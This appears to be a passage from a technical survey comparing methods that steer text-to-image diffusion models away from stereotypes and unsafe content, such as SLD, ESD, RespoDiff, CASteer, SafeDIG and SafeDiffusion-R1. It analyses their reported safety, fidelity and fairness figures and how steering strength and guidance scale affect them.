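Diversifying the people in an image can also go too far. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DALL-E 3 received the prompt "a family". The revised prompt described an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Spatially Gated Steering could produce a similar family, because it too assigns each person's group independently.

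Urman and colleagues collected revised prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They wrote 280 descriptions of everyday situations and submitted each one first in English with no country named, then in 31 combinations of language and place. The revisions for the United States were closest to those for prompts that named no country. Revisions for other places often added stock imagery, such as snow and pine trees for Finland, pyramids for Egypt and sombreros for Mexico. DALL-E 3's revision of "an opposition politician in Australia" included the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

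The researchers tested whether the revisions cause stereotyped pictures by giving the original and revised prompts to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two image models that don't rewrite prompts. A vision-language model then described the images. With the revised prompts, but not the originals, kangaroos became distinctive of the Australian pictures and pubs of the British ones. For India, the image models added some cultural markers even with the original prompts, and the revisions added others.

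This is good evidence that rewriting can add stereotypes, because each comparison used the same image model and settings. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings and revisions by one small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers chose partly for its cost. Their wider survey found similar stock images in all three commercial systems, but there the researchers couldn't separate the effect of rewriting from that of the image model in the same way.

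Prompt rewriting can also interfere with a steering gate. Imagen 4's language model rewrote "a couple" as a man with short dark hair and a woman with long brown hair. If a rewriter changed "a doctor" to "a man in a white coat", EquiSteer's gate would treat the gender as specified and leave the stereotype in place. An operator could avoid this by running the gate's single denoising step on the user's original prompt, or by instructing the rewriter not to add demographic details.

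Unlike the gate, a language model can look up facts. Wan and colleagues had one retrieve Wikipedia passages about the people in each historical event and add the relevant facts to the image prompt. With the diversity instruction included, this raised DALL-E 3's accuracy in depicting which racial groups were present from about 57% to 69%, slightly above its 65% without any instruction. A system could use the same step to decide which attributes a prompt leaves open and for whom, and then steer only those. It would still make mistakes on historical scenes, since almost a third of the judgments about racial groups were wrong even with the retrieved facts.

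## Steering away from unsafe content

Safety steering has one direction to avoid and ideally produces no unsafe images, so it doesn't need to set target shares for groups, draw a group at random or balance a batch. The difficulty is keeping the images from harmless prompts unchanged. If one request in 100 would produce an unsafe image, a correction applied to every request can improve that image, but it can only leave the other 99 alone or make them worse.

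### Guidance away from a list of harms

An early method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), corrects the network's noise prediction and doesn't touch its activations. Schramowski and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as the I2P test prompts. At each denoising step the network makes three predictions: one for the empty prompt (ε_∅), one for the user's prompt (ε_y), and one for a text that lists unwanted content such as violence and nudity (ε_S). In simplified form, the sampler combines them as

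ε̂ = ε_∅ + w · (ε_y − ε_∅ − μ · (ε_S − ε_∅))

where w is the guidance scale and μ is a weight for each number in the latent. The weight is zero wherever ε_y exceeds ε_S by more than a set threshold, which is meant to protect unrelated parts of the picture. Suppose the three predictions at one position are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With w = 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.95. With μ = 0.5, the bracket becomes 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0 and the result is 0.2, as if the user had typed nothing. Where the prompt and the unsafe text pull the same way, the correction also removes some of what the user asked for.

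ESD, a fine-tuning method that many papers use for comparison, builds a similar correction into the weights. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains, a frozen copy of the model makes one prediction with the unwanted concept c as the prompt and one without it. The model in training then learns to answer the prompt c with

ε_∅ − η · (ε_c − ε_∅)

For example, if η = 1 and the two predictions are 0.2 without the concept and 0.3 with it, the target is 0.1, so after training, naming the concept pushes the picture away from it. The ESD-x variant trains only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts that prompts name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and suits concepts that should disappear regardless of the prompt, such as nudity.

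### RespoDiff's safety vectors

RespoDiff applies the correction in the U-Net's bottleneck. For safety, Sreelatha and colleagues start from the prompt "a scene" instead of "a person" and train an "anti-violence" and an "anti-sexual" module for 1,500 iterations each. During training, they name the harm in a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance and steers the image away from that harm.

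Li and colleagues, who developed SDisc, had already used negative prompts in this way. They also tried learning a vector for sexual content and subtracting it, which worked less well. Vectors for vaguer concepts such as hate improved safety but reduced image quality more, so they kept only the vectors against sexual content and violence. RespoDiff covers the same two harms and adds the sum of its modules for every prompt.

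The table shows the results that Sreelatha and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The I2P rate is the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flags. FID and CLIP score are measured using COCO captions.

| Method | I2P rate | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 14.09 | 31.33 |
| SDisc | 0.27 | 15.98 | 31.03 |
| SLD | 0.20 | 18.76 | 29.75 |
| ESD | 0.32 | 13.68 | 30.43 |
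| RespoDiff | 0.16 | 17.89 | 31.10 |

The base model's overall rate of 0.27 is the error mentioned earlier, and it makes SDisc appear to do nothing and ESD appear to make the model less safe. Li and colleagues' original table has the same rates for the seven classes of harm but an overall rate of 0.41 for the base model. SDisc therefore reduced the rate from 0.41 to 0.27, and RespoDiff's reduction to 0.16 is larger than it appears in its paper.

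ESD's 0.32 also matches Li and colleagues' table. The result is modest because the ESD model they tested had unlearned only nudity. Its rate fell from 0.38 to 0.18 on sexual prompts, but only from 0.44 to 0.41 on violent prompts.

The FIDs for SLD and ESD seem to come from other papers. Schramowski and colleagues reported SLD's 18.76 for their strongest setting, which had an I2P rate of 9%, not 20%. ESD's developers published its 13.68, but Li and colleagues measured 15.36 when they ran ESD themselves. On the original figures, SLD's strongest setting cut the I2P rate further than RespoDiff did (from 39% to 9%, compared with 41% to 16%) and raised FID only slightly more (by 4.3 points, compared with 3.8). RespoDiff has a clearer advantage in prompt alignment, where its CLIP score fell by 0.2 points, while SLD's fell by 0.9 in Li and colleagues' measurement and by 1.6 in the table above.

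RespoDiff's safety steering raised FID from 14.09 to 17.89, which doesn't fit Sreelatha and colleagues' claim that the method removes unsafe output "without compromising image fidelity or alignment". The increase is twice that for SDisc, and RespoDiff's own gender steering raised FID only to 14.91. Ordinary captions evidently no longer produce the same mix of images, though the images may not look worse. On SDXL, FID rose only from 13.68 to 13.90, while the I2P rate fell from 0.34 to 0.17.

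RespoDiff also reduced harms that neither module was trained on. The rate fell from 0.44 to 0.16 for self-harm, from 0.41 to 0.15 for hate and from 0.34 to 0.13 for illegal activity. Some of this reduction probably comes from overlap between the classes, because a self-harm prompt can produce blood, which the "anti-violence" module should suppress. The modules may also have learned a broader change, such as making scenes calmer, which would reduce other harms but also alter harmless pictures.

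SDisc's vectors can also supplement other methods. When Li and colleagues added them to SLD, the I2P rate fell from 0.20 to 0.16, the same as RespoDiff's.

### CASteer: removing only what is present

RespoDiff adds the same correction to a battle scene and a bowl of fruit. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, describe a method that first measures how much of the concept is present. For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it works as follows:

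1. Write 210 pairs of prompts that are the same except that one includes the concept.
2. Generate images from both prompts in each pair, and record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.
3. Average the outputs over image positions and over pairs, subtract the average without the concept from the average with it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a steering vector s for each layer and step.
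4. When a user's prompt arrives, calculate how far the activation h_k at each image position k points along s.
5. Where the result is positive, subtract a multiple of it. Leave all other positions unchanged.

In symbols, the last two steps are

h_k′ = h_k − β · max(s · h_k, 0) · s

Suppose s = (1, 0) and h_k = (3, 4), which has length 5. With β = 1 the result is (0, 4), which contains none of the concept but has length 4. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which gives (−3, 4), the mirror image of the original activation. Its length is still 5, so later layers receive activations of the usual size.

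At β = 2, the maximum in the formula, which the researchers call clipping, stops the formula from reversing positions that already point away from nudity. For example, a position with h_k = (−3, 4) stays unchanged, but without clipping it would become (3, 4), which points towards nudity. The version with clipping did better on every overall measure in the main tests, including safety, FID and prompt alignment.

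Without clipping, an operator can multiply the correction into the layer's weight matrix once, after which it takes no extra time. This works for models that use a single vector per layer at all steps, such as SDXL. But it permanently edits the weights, so the operator can no longer turn the correction off for a single request.

CASteer's correction shrinks to nothing where the concept is absent, so it doesn't need a separate gate, unlike *EquiSteer*, which builds on the same vectors. For example, Gaintseva and colleagues built a vector for the cartoon dog Snoopy. Its dot products were high only at the positions where Snoopy appeared, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog.

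The nudity vectors cut the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected on the I2P prompts from 646 to 7. To cover the full range of harms, the researchers averaged the vectors for seven kinds of unsafe content, which lowered the I2P rate from 48.9% to 25.6%, compared with 33.7% for SLD and 32.8% for ESD-u. SLD and ESD performed almost equally here, although SLD did much better than ESD in Li and colleagues' tests. SLD's rank depends partly on which of its several strength settings the researchers choose.

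CASteer reduced sexual content from 60.2% to 20.7%, but hate only from 44.2% to 29.0%, perhaps because hate has no single visual form that a vector could represent.

On COCO captions, FID improved from 14.04 to 13.02, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 31.09. However, Gaintseva and colleagues measured both with the nudity vectors, not with the average of seven vectors that produced the 25.6%. That average is likely to overlap with more harmless content, so it could reduce fidelity more.

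### Sparse autoencoders for diffusion transformers

The newer multimodal transformers have neither a bottleneck nor separate cross-attention layers. For these models, *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* introduced SafeDIG in May 2026. SafeDIG uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a small number of active features. The candidate sites in FLUX.1-dev are the text encoder, the earlier blocks that keep separate weights for text and image, and the later blocks that merge the two.

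1. Rewrite each harmful prompt as a similar safe one. Record the activations for both prompts and subtract the harmful one from the safe one.
2. Score each place by how well these differences match the harm's text description and the image tokens, and by how stable the resulting correction is. Subtract a penalty for computing cost and for large changes.
3. Train an autoencoder on the differences for known harms.
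4. For a new harm, keep the autoencoder's encoder fixed and retrain only its decoder on a few examples.
5. During generation, apply one of two operations to the activation h.

The operations are

Blend: h′ = (1 − β)h + βĥ

Repel: h′ = h − γ(ĥ_harm − h)

where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and ĥ_harm is a reconstruction from the harmful features alone. If h = 4 and ĥ = 2, blending with β = 0.25 gives 3.5. If ĥ_harm = 6, repelling with γ = 0.25 also gives 3.5. Blending pulls the activation towards a safe version, while repelling pushes it away from a harmful one.

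The main test used six I2P classes as the known harms and sexual content as the new one, with ten images per prompt.

| Model | Unsafe images, all classes | Unsafe images, sexual prompts | Prompts with at least one unsafe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base | 24.7% | 16.5% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, SafeDIG | 11.5% | 8.0% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, base | 45.7% | 29.6% | 77.8% |
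| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, SafeDIG | 25.7% | 16.2% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG roughly halved the unsafe rate on both models. The best competing methods lowered it only to 21.0% on FLUX.1-dev and 35.9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, though the researchers had to adapt these methods to the new architecture, which may have weakened them. Even with SafeDIG, more than half the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large still gave at least one unsafe image in ten tries (last column), which matters for services that offer several pictures per request.

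Protection against a new harm depended on having examples of it. Before adaptation, the autoencoder in the blocks with separate weights hardly changed the rate for sexual content on FLUX.1-dev (16.2%, against 16.5% for the base model). Retraining the decoder lowered it to 11.8%. In the merged blocks, adaptation brought the rate for sexual content to 14.7%, but the rate across all classes was then 24.4%, about the same as with no steering. With violence as the new harm, the merged blocks did even worse. The researchers conclude that steering should act before the content becomes entangled with fine visual detail.

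The full method's 8.0% is much better than the result of steering at any one of the three places, even though the method chooses among the same three. The choice between blending and repelling, or the strength, probably explains the difference. The FIDs in the paper's main tables come from the weaker single-place tests: 1.4 for the text encoder, 6.4 for the separate-weight blocks and 11.9 for the merged ones, all after adaptation. FLUX.1-dev usually scores about 20 against photographs, so these figures are probably distances from the model's own unsteered images. Steering later in the model seems to change the images more, but these FIDs don't measure the full method's loss of fidelity.

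### One vector for the text tokens

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, present a simpler method for the same kind of model that requires no training. They began by adding random noise to the output of one block at a time. Noise in an early block made the picture unrecognisable, and noise in a late block changed only small details. Noise in a middle block changed the main subject, such as a celebrity's face, so they looked for the steering vector there.

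For each unwanted concept, the method uses pairs of prompts such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman". At block 10 of the 24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, halfway through denoising, it takes the activations of the text tokens that differ between the prompts and subtracts the unwanted version from the safe one. The average difference over all pairs, scaled to a chosen length, is the steering vector. The method adds this vector to every text token in blocks 3 to 10 at every denoising step.

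Steering needs to cover several consecutive blocks. In tests on celebrities, a detector recognised the person in 60.2% of the unsteered images and in 2.0% after steering in blocks 3 to 10. Steering in several middle blocks alone lowered this only to 54.7%. A vector taken from the early blocks lowered it to 0.2%, but only by distorting the whole picture until the person disappeared.

In FairFlow's tests on Stable Diffusion 3, by contrast, untrained difference vectors barely changed the gender balance. FairFlow's vectors act on image tokens in six scattered layers, whereas the vectors here act on text tokens in eight consecutive blocks. The steering strengths also differ, so it isn't clear which change made the untrained vector work.

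The method lowered the NudeNet nudity score from 0.739 to 0.220 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.359 to 0.023 on FLUX.1-dev. An ordinary negative prompt came close on the first model, at 0.296, but had no effect on the second (0.364). The method also had the lowest scores of those compared on four sets of adversarial prompts, at most 0.057 on FLUX.1-dev, though such tests cover only known attacks.

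### Training the weights instead

*SafeDiffusion-R1* describes a fine-tuning method that also uses a steering direction, but only in the training reward. The model generates several images for each prompt, scores them, and adjusts its weights so that images with above-average scores become more likely. The score is the similarity between an image and its prompt in a CLIP-like embedding space. For unsafe prompts, training first shifts the prompt's vector towards safe descriptions:

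z′ = (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

Here z is the prompt's vector, v is the direction from unsafe to safe descriptions, and α is 0.5. For an unsafe prompt, the reward is therefore higher for pictures that match a safer version of the prompt.

Training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduced the I2P rate from 48.9% to 18.1%, lower than CASteer's 25.6%. The rate for violence fell from 46.3% to 17.3%, even though the unsafe training prompts all concerned nudity. This variant also reduced nudity detections from 646 to 31. Another variant, trained without safe descriptions, reduced them to 15 but had an I2P rate of 33.4%. The paper's abstract reports the 18.1% and the 15 detections together, although they come from different variants.

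Fine-tuning can also teach the model other skills. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures show the right objects, colours and positions, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. Most of that gain probably comes from the roughly 7,100 training prompts similar to GenEval's, since training on nudity prompts alone raised the score only to 44.1%. However, FID on 3,000 COCO captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, while ESD scored 40.73. The researchers attribute the worse FID to training on synthetic images and think it reflects changed content more than poor quality.

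A full training run takes about 72 GPU hours. CASteer's nudity vectors require prompts for only 210 image pairs, and an operator can calculate vectors for another harm without risking the existing protection.

### Effects on harmless prompts

The next table shows each method's effect on images generated from COCO captions. Only the change within a row is meaningful, because the studies use different models and sample sizes. CLIP scores are out of 100.

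| Method and model | FID before and after | CLIP score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RespoDiff, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.09, 17.89 | 31.33, 31.10 |
| RespoDiff, SDXL | 13.68, 13.90 | 32.19, 32.10 |
| CASteer (nudity), Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.04, 13.02 | 31.34, 31.09 |
| Text-token vector (nudity), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17.85, 18.60 | 32.9, 29.9 |
| Text-token vector (nudity), FLUX.1-dev | 19.83, 20.12 | 31.9, 31.6 |
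| SafeDiffusion-R1, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 37.35, 52.28 | 31.3, 31.1 |

Prompt alignment fell most on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by three points. FID rose by less than one point in the same test, so measuring only image quality would have missed the loss. A likely cause is that the vector acts on every text token of every prompt, including prompts unrelated to nudity. The loss also depends on the concept being removed, since vectors against artists' styles lowered the score on the same model by only 0.4. Every rival method in the nudity test lost more alignment.

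NudeNet's counts on I2P include feet, bellies and armpits, which are often visible in harmless pictures, so they give some indication of how steering affects images closer to unsafe content. The table lists these body parts separately from the others.

| Method | Chests, genitals and buttocks | Feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 304 | 342 |
| SLD | 72 | 140 |
| ESD-u | 33 | 88 |
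| CASteer | 7 | 0 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main variant | 4 | 27 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, variant without safe descriptions | 3 | 12 |

CASteer has a lower total count than both variants of SafeDiffusion-R1, but only because NudeNet found no feet, bellies or armpits in its images. Both SafeDiffusion-R1 variants left fewer of the parts that most people would call nudity. CASteer's zero in the last column would be a drawback for a user who wants a picture of a swimmer or someone in sandals.

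Medical and artistic prompts are harder still. The main results for these methods don't include false-alarm rates for anatomical drawings, breastfeeding advice or classical nudes. CASteer's selectivity is unlikely to protect such pictures, because its vector measures whether nudity is present, not whether it is acceptable. RespoDiff doesn't check for nudity at all. In the closest published evidence, Gaintseva and colleagues removed Snoopy and found that CASteer largely preserved Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, while ESD noticeably altered both. That test covers concepts similar to the removed one, but a medical drawing contains the removed concept itself.

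Until researchers test these methods on harmless prompts like RevGen's, an operator who serves hospitals or art schools would have to compare steered and unsteered pictures on their own prompts. They could then turn steering off for those users if it uses a stored vector, but would need a second copy of the model if it uses fine-tuned weights.

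## What steering costs in fidelity and how to set its strength

Every steering method has a strength setting, which must be high enough to remove the stereotype or unsafe content but low enough not to damage the image. Most papers report only one setting per method, which makes the loss of fidelity look like a fixed property of the method. The few that report several settings show that the fidelity lost for a given further improvement in fairness or safety can change tenfold within one method.

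### Why fidelity falls

A steering direction usually changes more than its target attribute. When d'Audiffret and colleagues guided a small face generator towards eyeglasses, the gender split also shifted, from about 57/43 to 74/26 at the highest strength. RespoDiff has a similar side effect. Its concept vector approximates the change from "a person" to "a woman", and it lowers the CLIP score on profession prompts from 27.51 to 26.12 when used without the second vector, which is meant to preserve the image. The phrase "a woman" doesn't mention a job, so the vector probably pulls a doctor towards a woman with no particular job.

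Chen and colleagues warn that a vector fitted directly to the difference between two prompts also picks up changes in background and lighting, which can harm image quality. Their own test doesn't show this harm. With the raw difference vectors, MUSIQ, an image-quality score, stayed between 0.747 and 0.749, about the same as the base model's. But those vectors barely changed the balance of gender or race, so they may have been too weak to harm quality.

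Strong steering also moves activations outside the range that occurred in training. Restoring each activation's original length, as FairFlow does, only partly fixes this, because a strongly steered activation still points in a very different direction. In the earlier example, the original content kept 82% of its size after rescaling, but with a steering vector three times as long it would keep only 43%. The result also depends on which layers are steered. In example images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zaleska and colleagues changed the attribute cleanly by steering the three layers with the best probes, but steering the three with the worst probes produced severe artefacts.

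Guidance can make pictures more alike because it favours typical examples. In theory, guiding towards a score f with strength γ multiplies each image's relative probability by e^{γf}. Suppose portraits facing the camera score 0.3, portraits looking away score 0.2, and both are equally common without guidance. The share facing the camera then rises to 73% at γ = 10 and 95% at γ = 30. This fits the six guided faces from Debias Anything, which all turned towards the viewer.

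The numerical evidence for lost variety is weaker. One version of the diversity term raised the Vendi score from 6.62 to 7.03. d'Audiffret and colleagues interpret this gain as restoring variety that fairness guidance had removed, but the comparison includes only guided models, so the term may have added variety that the original generator lacked. For FairFlow's stored vectors, the only reported fidelity measures are CLIP score and MUSIQ, which do not reflect a loss of variety.

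One strength can't suit every attribute or prompt. On the small face generator, d'Audiffret and colleagues selected strengths of 5 for gender and 200 for eyeglasses for image quality. On FLUX.1-dev, FairFlow uses a strength of 7 for gender, 5 for race, and 2 for the two together. The same strength can also have different effects on different prompts. With one strength for all occupations, Debias Anything produced 51% women for doctors and 77% for receptionists. A higher strength might help with receptionists, but it would also steer the pictures of doctors harder, and those are already balanced.

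### RespoDiff at three settings

RespoDiff controls the trade-off through λ, the weight on staying close to the base model during training. Sreelatha and colleagues trained gender vectors for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three values:

| λ | Deviation ratio | CLIP score, professions | CLIP score, COCO | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 26.12 | 29.93 | 15.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 27.30 | 30.67 | 14.91 |
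| 4 | 0.29 | 27.53 | 31.24 | 14.17 |
| Base model | 0.68 | 27.51 | 31.33 | 14.09 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 improves the CLIP score on COCO by 0.74 and worsens the deviation ratio by 0.02, or about 0.03 per CLIP point. Raising λ from 0.5 to 4 improves the score by another 0.57 and worsens the deviation ratio by 0.15, or 0.26 per point. The same gain in fidelity therefore worsens the deviation ratio nearly ten times as much in the second interval.

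Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 may not reduce fairness at all. The average deviation ratio rises by 0.02, but with 150 images for each of 36 professions, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so the rise could be chance. The change also recovers 85% of the alignment lost on profession prompts and 53% of the alignment lost on COCO captions, so there is little reason to use λ = 0.

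The case for stopping at λ = 0.5 is weaker. Sreelatha and colleagues call it a "knee point", but they tested only three settings, so the loss of fidelity could start to grow anywhere between 0 and 4. An operator who cannot accept any loss of alignment on profession prompts might prefer λ = 4, which still removes 57% of the measured imbalance. Trying values in between requires training new vectors, because λ is used only during training.

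A second experiment was meant to show that RespoDiff needs two separately trained vectors. The alternative, one vector trained on the sum of both losses, would have a clear stopping point. If the vector could produce any prediction, the combined loss would be lowest when the prediction had moved 1/(1 + λ) of the way from "a person" to "a woman", which is two thirds of the way at λ = 0.5 and one fifth at λ = 4.

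We can't tell from the published results whether this simpler design is worse. In the table, the single vector has a deviation ratio of 0.16, but its other three figures (26.12, 15.63 and 29.93) are identical to those for the concept vector alone. Two different training procedures are very unlikely to match to the last digit on three measures, so this is probably a copying error. The single vector also has the lower deviation ratio in the accompanying text, which contradicts the table.

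### When stronger steering stops helping

An operator can change FairFlow's strength without retraining. Chen and colleagues compared low, default (3) and high strengths on Stable Diffusion 3. Each cell gives the fairness score F, where 1 means equal shares, followed by the image-quality score MUSIQ.

| Strength | Gender | Race | Gender and race jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 / 0.749 | 0.176 / 0.749 | 0.156 / 0.749 |
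| Low | 0.467 / 0.721 | 0.396 / 0.736 | 0.414 / 0.701 |
| Default | 0.597 / 0.739 | 0.656 / 0.736 | 0.494 / 0.670 |
| High | 0.621 / 0.656 | 0.598 / 0.723 | 0.336 / 0.551 |

Raising the steering strength from default to high reduces image quality in all three cases. Fairness improves slightly for gender but falls for race and for the two attributes together. With about 600 images per setting, sampling error could explain the gain for gender and perhaps the loss for race, but not the drop from 0.494 to 0.336 for the two together.

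Damage to the faces is a likely cause of that drop. Prompt alignment fell from 0.679 to 0.618 at the same time, and DeepFace may assign distorted faces disproportionately to a few groups. The vectors for some combinations may also overpower the intended attribute. Whatever the cause, increasing the strength until the groups balance isn't safe, because the balance can get worse again.

Chen and colleagues write that a lower strength preserves image quality better, but their results support this only for the joint setting. For race, MUSIQ is the same at the low and default strengths, and for gender it is lower at the low strength. Weaker steering is unlikely to damage images more, so MUSIQ differences of about 0.02 may be too small to interpret.

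Debias Anything shows the same limit in more detail. d'Audiffret and colleagues varied its steering strength for eyeglasses on the small face generator, which takes no prompt. The table shows the share of faces with glasses, calculated from their fairness discrepancies. The target was 50%.

| Strength | Faces with glasses | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 16.2 |
| 100 | 19% | 12.1 |
| 200 | 27% | 11.6 |
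| 400 | 36% | 15.5 |
| 600 | 39% | 21.2 |

FID improves at first, probably because half the reference photographs show glasses and the generated set becomes more like them. The faces could already be deteriorating without raising FID. Between strengths 200 and 600, FID rises from 11.6 to 21.2, while the share with glasses grows by only 12 percentage points. More than half of that FID increase comes after strength 400, when the share grows by three points.

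Raising the steering strength from 10 to 50 improves gender balance too little to matter. The larger group falls from about 50.7% to 50.1% of the faces, while FID worsens from 6.4 to 8.1.

### How the guidance scale changes the result

A carefully chosen strength can still fail if users change the guidance scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide the total bias of a group's share into two parts:

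total bias = (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

They call the first part guidance bias and the second model bias. For a model without debiasing, the reference guidance scale is w = 1, where guidance is off. For a debiased model, it is the scale at which the developers tuned the debiasing.

Guidance bias arises because the scale acts as an exponent. In theory, the ratio of men to women at scale w is

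P_w(man) / P_w(woman) = P_0(man) / P_0(woman) · E[fʷ | man] / E[fʷ | woman]

where f measures how well an image fits the prompt according to the model's own predictions, E is an average over images, and P_0 is the share without the prompt. Suppose P_0 is one half for each gender, and f for "engineer" is 1.2 times as large for men as for women. Men then make up 55% of the images at w = 1 and 80% at w = 7.5. Real generation only approximates this formula, but the example shows how a slight preference can become a strong one.

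Kim and colleagues generated 300 images for each of 33 occupations at each of five scales. On FLUX.2, a successor to FLUX.1, the share of women in images of an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales of 1 and 5. In a toy experiment with coloured digits, about two thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest scales, so a test that starts at a moderate scale can miss most of the change.

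A higher guidance scale doesn't always strengthen the gender stereotype. On FLUX.2, it increased the share of the real-world majority gender for 96% of prompts about male-dominated occupations, but for only 40% of prompts about female-dominated ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's prediction for the empty prompt, which leans towards women. Guidance subtracts that prediction, which pushes the image towards men.

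The gender balance of debiased models also changes with the scale. The researchers took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned with FDF at a scale of 7.5 and varied the scale from 2.5 to 12.5. Women's share changed by an average of 19.3 points per occupation, compared with 13.2 points for UCE. The overall level of bias was more stable. For FDF, women's share was an average of 13.7 points away from 50% at a scale of 7.5 and 14.1 points away across all five scales, so some occupations must have become more balanced at other scales while others became less balanced.

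Separate FDF models retuned for each scale still varied by 17.9 points because each had its own remaining bias. Training one FDF model on randomly chosen scales reduced the variation to 12.0 points but raised the average bias to 16.5.

The researchers' own method, StayFair, instead shifts the empty prompt's embedding along a gender direction by an amount α. For each prompt, it generates images at the lowest and highest scales and adjusts α until the share of women is about the same at both. This cut the variation from 19.3 to 9.4 points for FDF and from 15.9 to 8.4 on unmodified FLUX.2, with almost no change in prompt alignment or image quality.

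Shares can stay constant and still be unequal. On FLUX.2 with StayFair, women's share at the worst scale was still an average of 36 points away from 50%. The search also requires many images per prompt. A faster version looks up α after generating only ten images, but on Stable Diffusion 3 it reduced the variation from 9.9 points to only 8.6, while the full search reduced it to 7.8. The faster version's candidate values for α stopped at 50, but the full search selected 75 for writers.

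Kim and colleagues also tested two methods that assign a gender to each image. Fair Diffusion became less effective at high scales as the prompt's influence outgrew that of the method's separate guidance term. Weak Guidance, which adds the attribute to the prompt's embedding, was less effective at low scales.

They didn't test steering vectors, but the guidance formula suggests that vectors would have the same two problems. Suppose a vector changes the network's prediction by δ. FairFlow adds its vectors in both passes on Stable Diffusion 3, with and without the prompt. If δ is the same in both, the combined prediction changes by

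δ + w · (δ − δ) = δ

In Fair Diffusion, the steering effect stays constant while the prompt's contribution grows with the guidance scale w. Zaleska and colleagues add the ICM vector only in the pass with the prompt, so if the vector changes that pass's prediction by δ, the combined prediction changes by w · δ. A δ of 0.1 becomes 0.25 at a scale of 2.5 and 0.75 at 7.5. The steering effect then grows in proportion to the prompt's contribution, but it may be too weak at low scales and damage the picture at high ones. An operator who lets users change the guidance scale needs to test the steering strength across the whole permitted range.

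### Combining fairness and fidelity in one score

Comparing strengths would be easier with a single number. Chen and colleagues first combine prompt alignment and image quality into a fidelity score U, measured relative to the base model, then combine U with the fairness score F:

U = √( (CLIP / CLIP_base) · (MUSIQ / MUSIQ_base) )

T = 2FU / (F + U)

T is the harmonic mean of F and U, which is low if either is close to zero. In practice, U rarely gets close to zero, so T can hide severe damage.

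Fair Diffusion's gender result on Stable Diffusion 3 shows how little a large loss of fidelity can lower the combined score T. Image quality fell from 0.749 to 0.484 (35%) and prompt alignment from 0.707 to 0.583 (18%), so the fidelity term is U = √(0.825 × 0.646) = 0.73. With a fairness term of F = 0.648, T is 0.687, the second-best gender score in the comparison, behind FairFlow's 0.744. With no loss of fidelity, T would have been 0.786, only 0.10 higher. Weak Guidance kept almost all of the base model's fidelity but scored 0.461 because its F was 0.300.

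The score T is just as unhelpful for choosing FairFlow's strength. At the high setting for gender, T works out to 0.742, almost the same as the default's 0.744, even though MUSIQ is 11% lower.

The formula also fixes how fairness trades off against fidelity. A perfectly balanced generator that lost half its alignment and half its quality would score 0.667, the same as one with an F of 0.5 and no loss of fidelity. Few users would consider the two equally useful. Separate limits on alignment and quality would make explicit how much loss of each is acceptable.

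### Results with no measured cost

Steering lowers FID in some published results. DiffLens reduced it from 120.06 to 112.83 while balancing gender, and RespoDiff reduced it from 14.09 to 12.82 while balancing race. A change in the mix of people could explain these drops even if no individual image improved.

The pattern across methods suggests that much of DiffLens's improvement in FID comes from changing the mix of people in the images. Its FID improved most for age, falling from 120.06 to 99.17. The base model draws almost everyone as 20 to 59 years old, whereas the reference photographs also include children and older people. The other methods that greatly improved the age balance (SDisc, ICM and Debias Anything) also had FIDs below the base model's, between 110.6 and 114.9. The three methods that left age badly unbalanced had FIDs between 147.7 and 200.9.

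DiffLens looks worse on prompt alignment. If its alignment scores are rescaled cosine similarities, alignment fell by 1.3 points on the usual CLIP scale for gender and by 2.0 points for age. Age therefore had the largest loss of alignment, although it had the best FID.

Average similarity can also understate how much steering changes an image when a method doesn't steer every image. Most of the base model's images already show white adults, so Zaleska and colleagues apply no vector when the random draw selects "adult" or "white". That leaves about a third of the images unsteered for age and a quarter for race. The average similarity to the original images was 0.920 for age and 0.910 for race. If the unsteered images are identical to the originals, the steered ones average only 0.88 in both cases, closer to the 0.850 for gender, where ICM steers every image.

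RespoDiff's improvement in FID from race steering is harder to explain by demographic mix, because the method aims for equal numbers of Black, Asian and white people, which is unlikely to be the mix in COCO's photographs. The base model's FID came from an earlier paper, so a difference in procedure may have contributed. The improvement also did not appear on SDXL, where race steering raised FID by about one point. Other measures suggest that steering did little damage to Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, but not that it improved them. The CLIP score was unchanged on profession prompts and fell from 31.33 to 31.02 on COCO captions.

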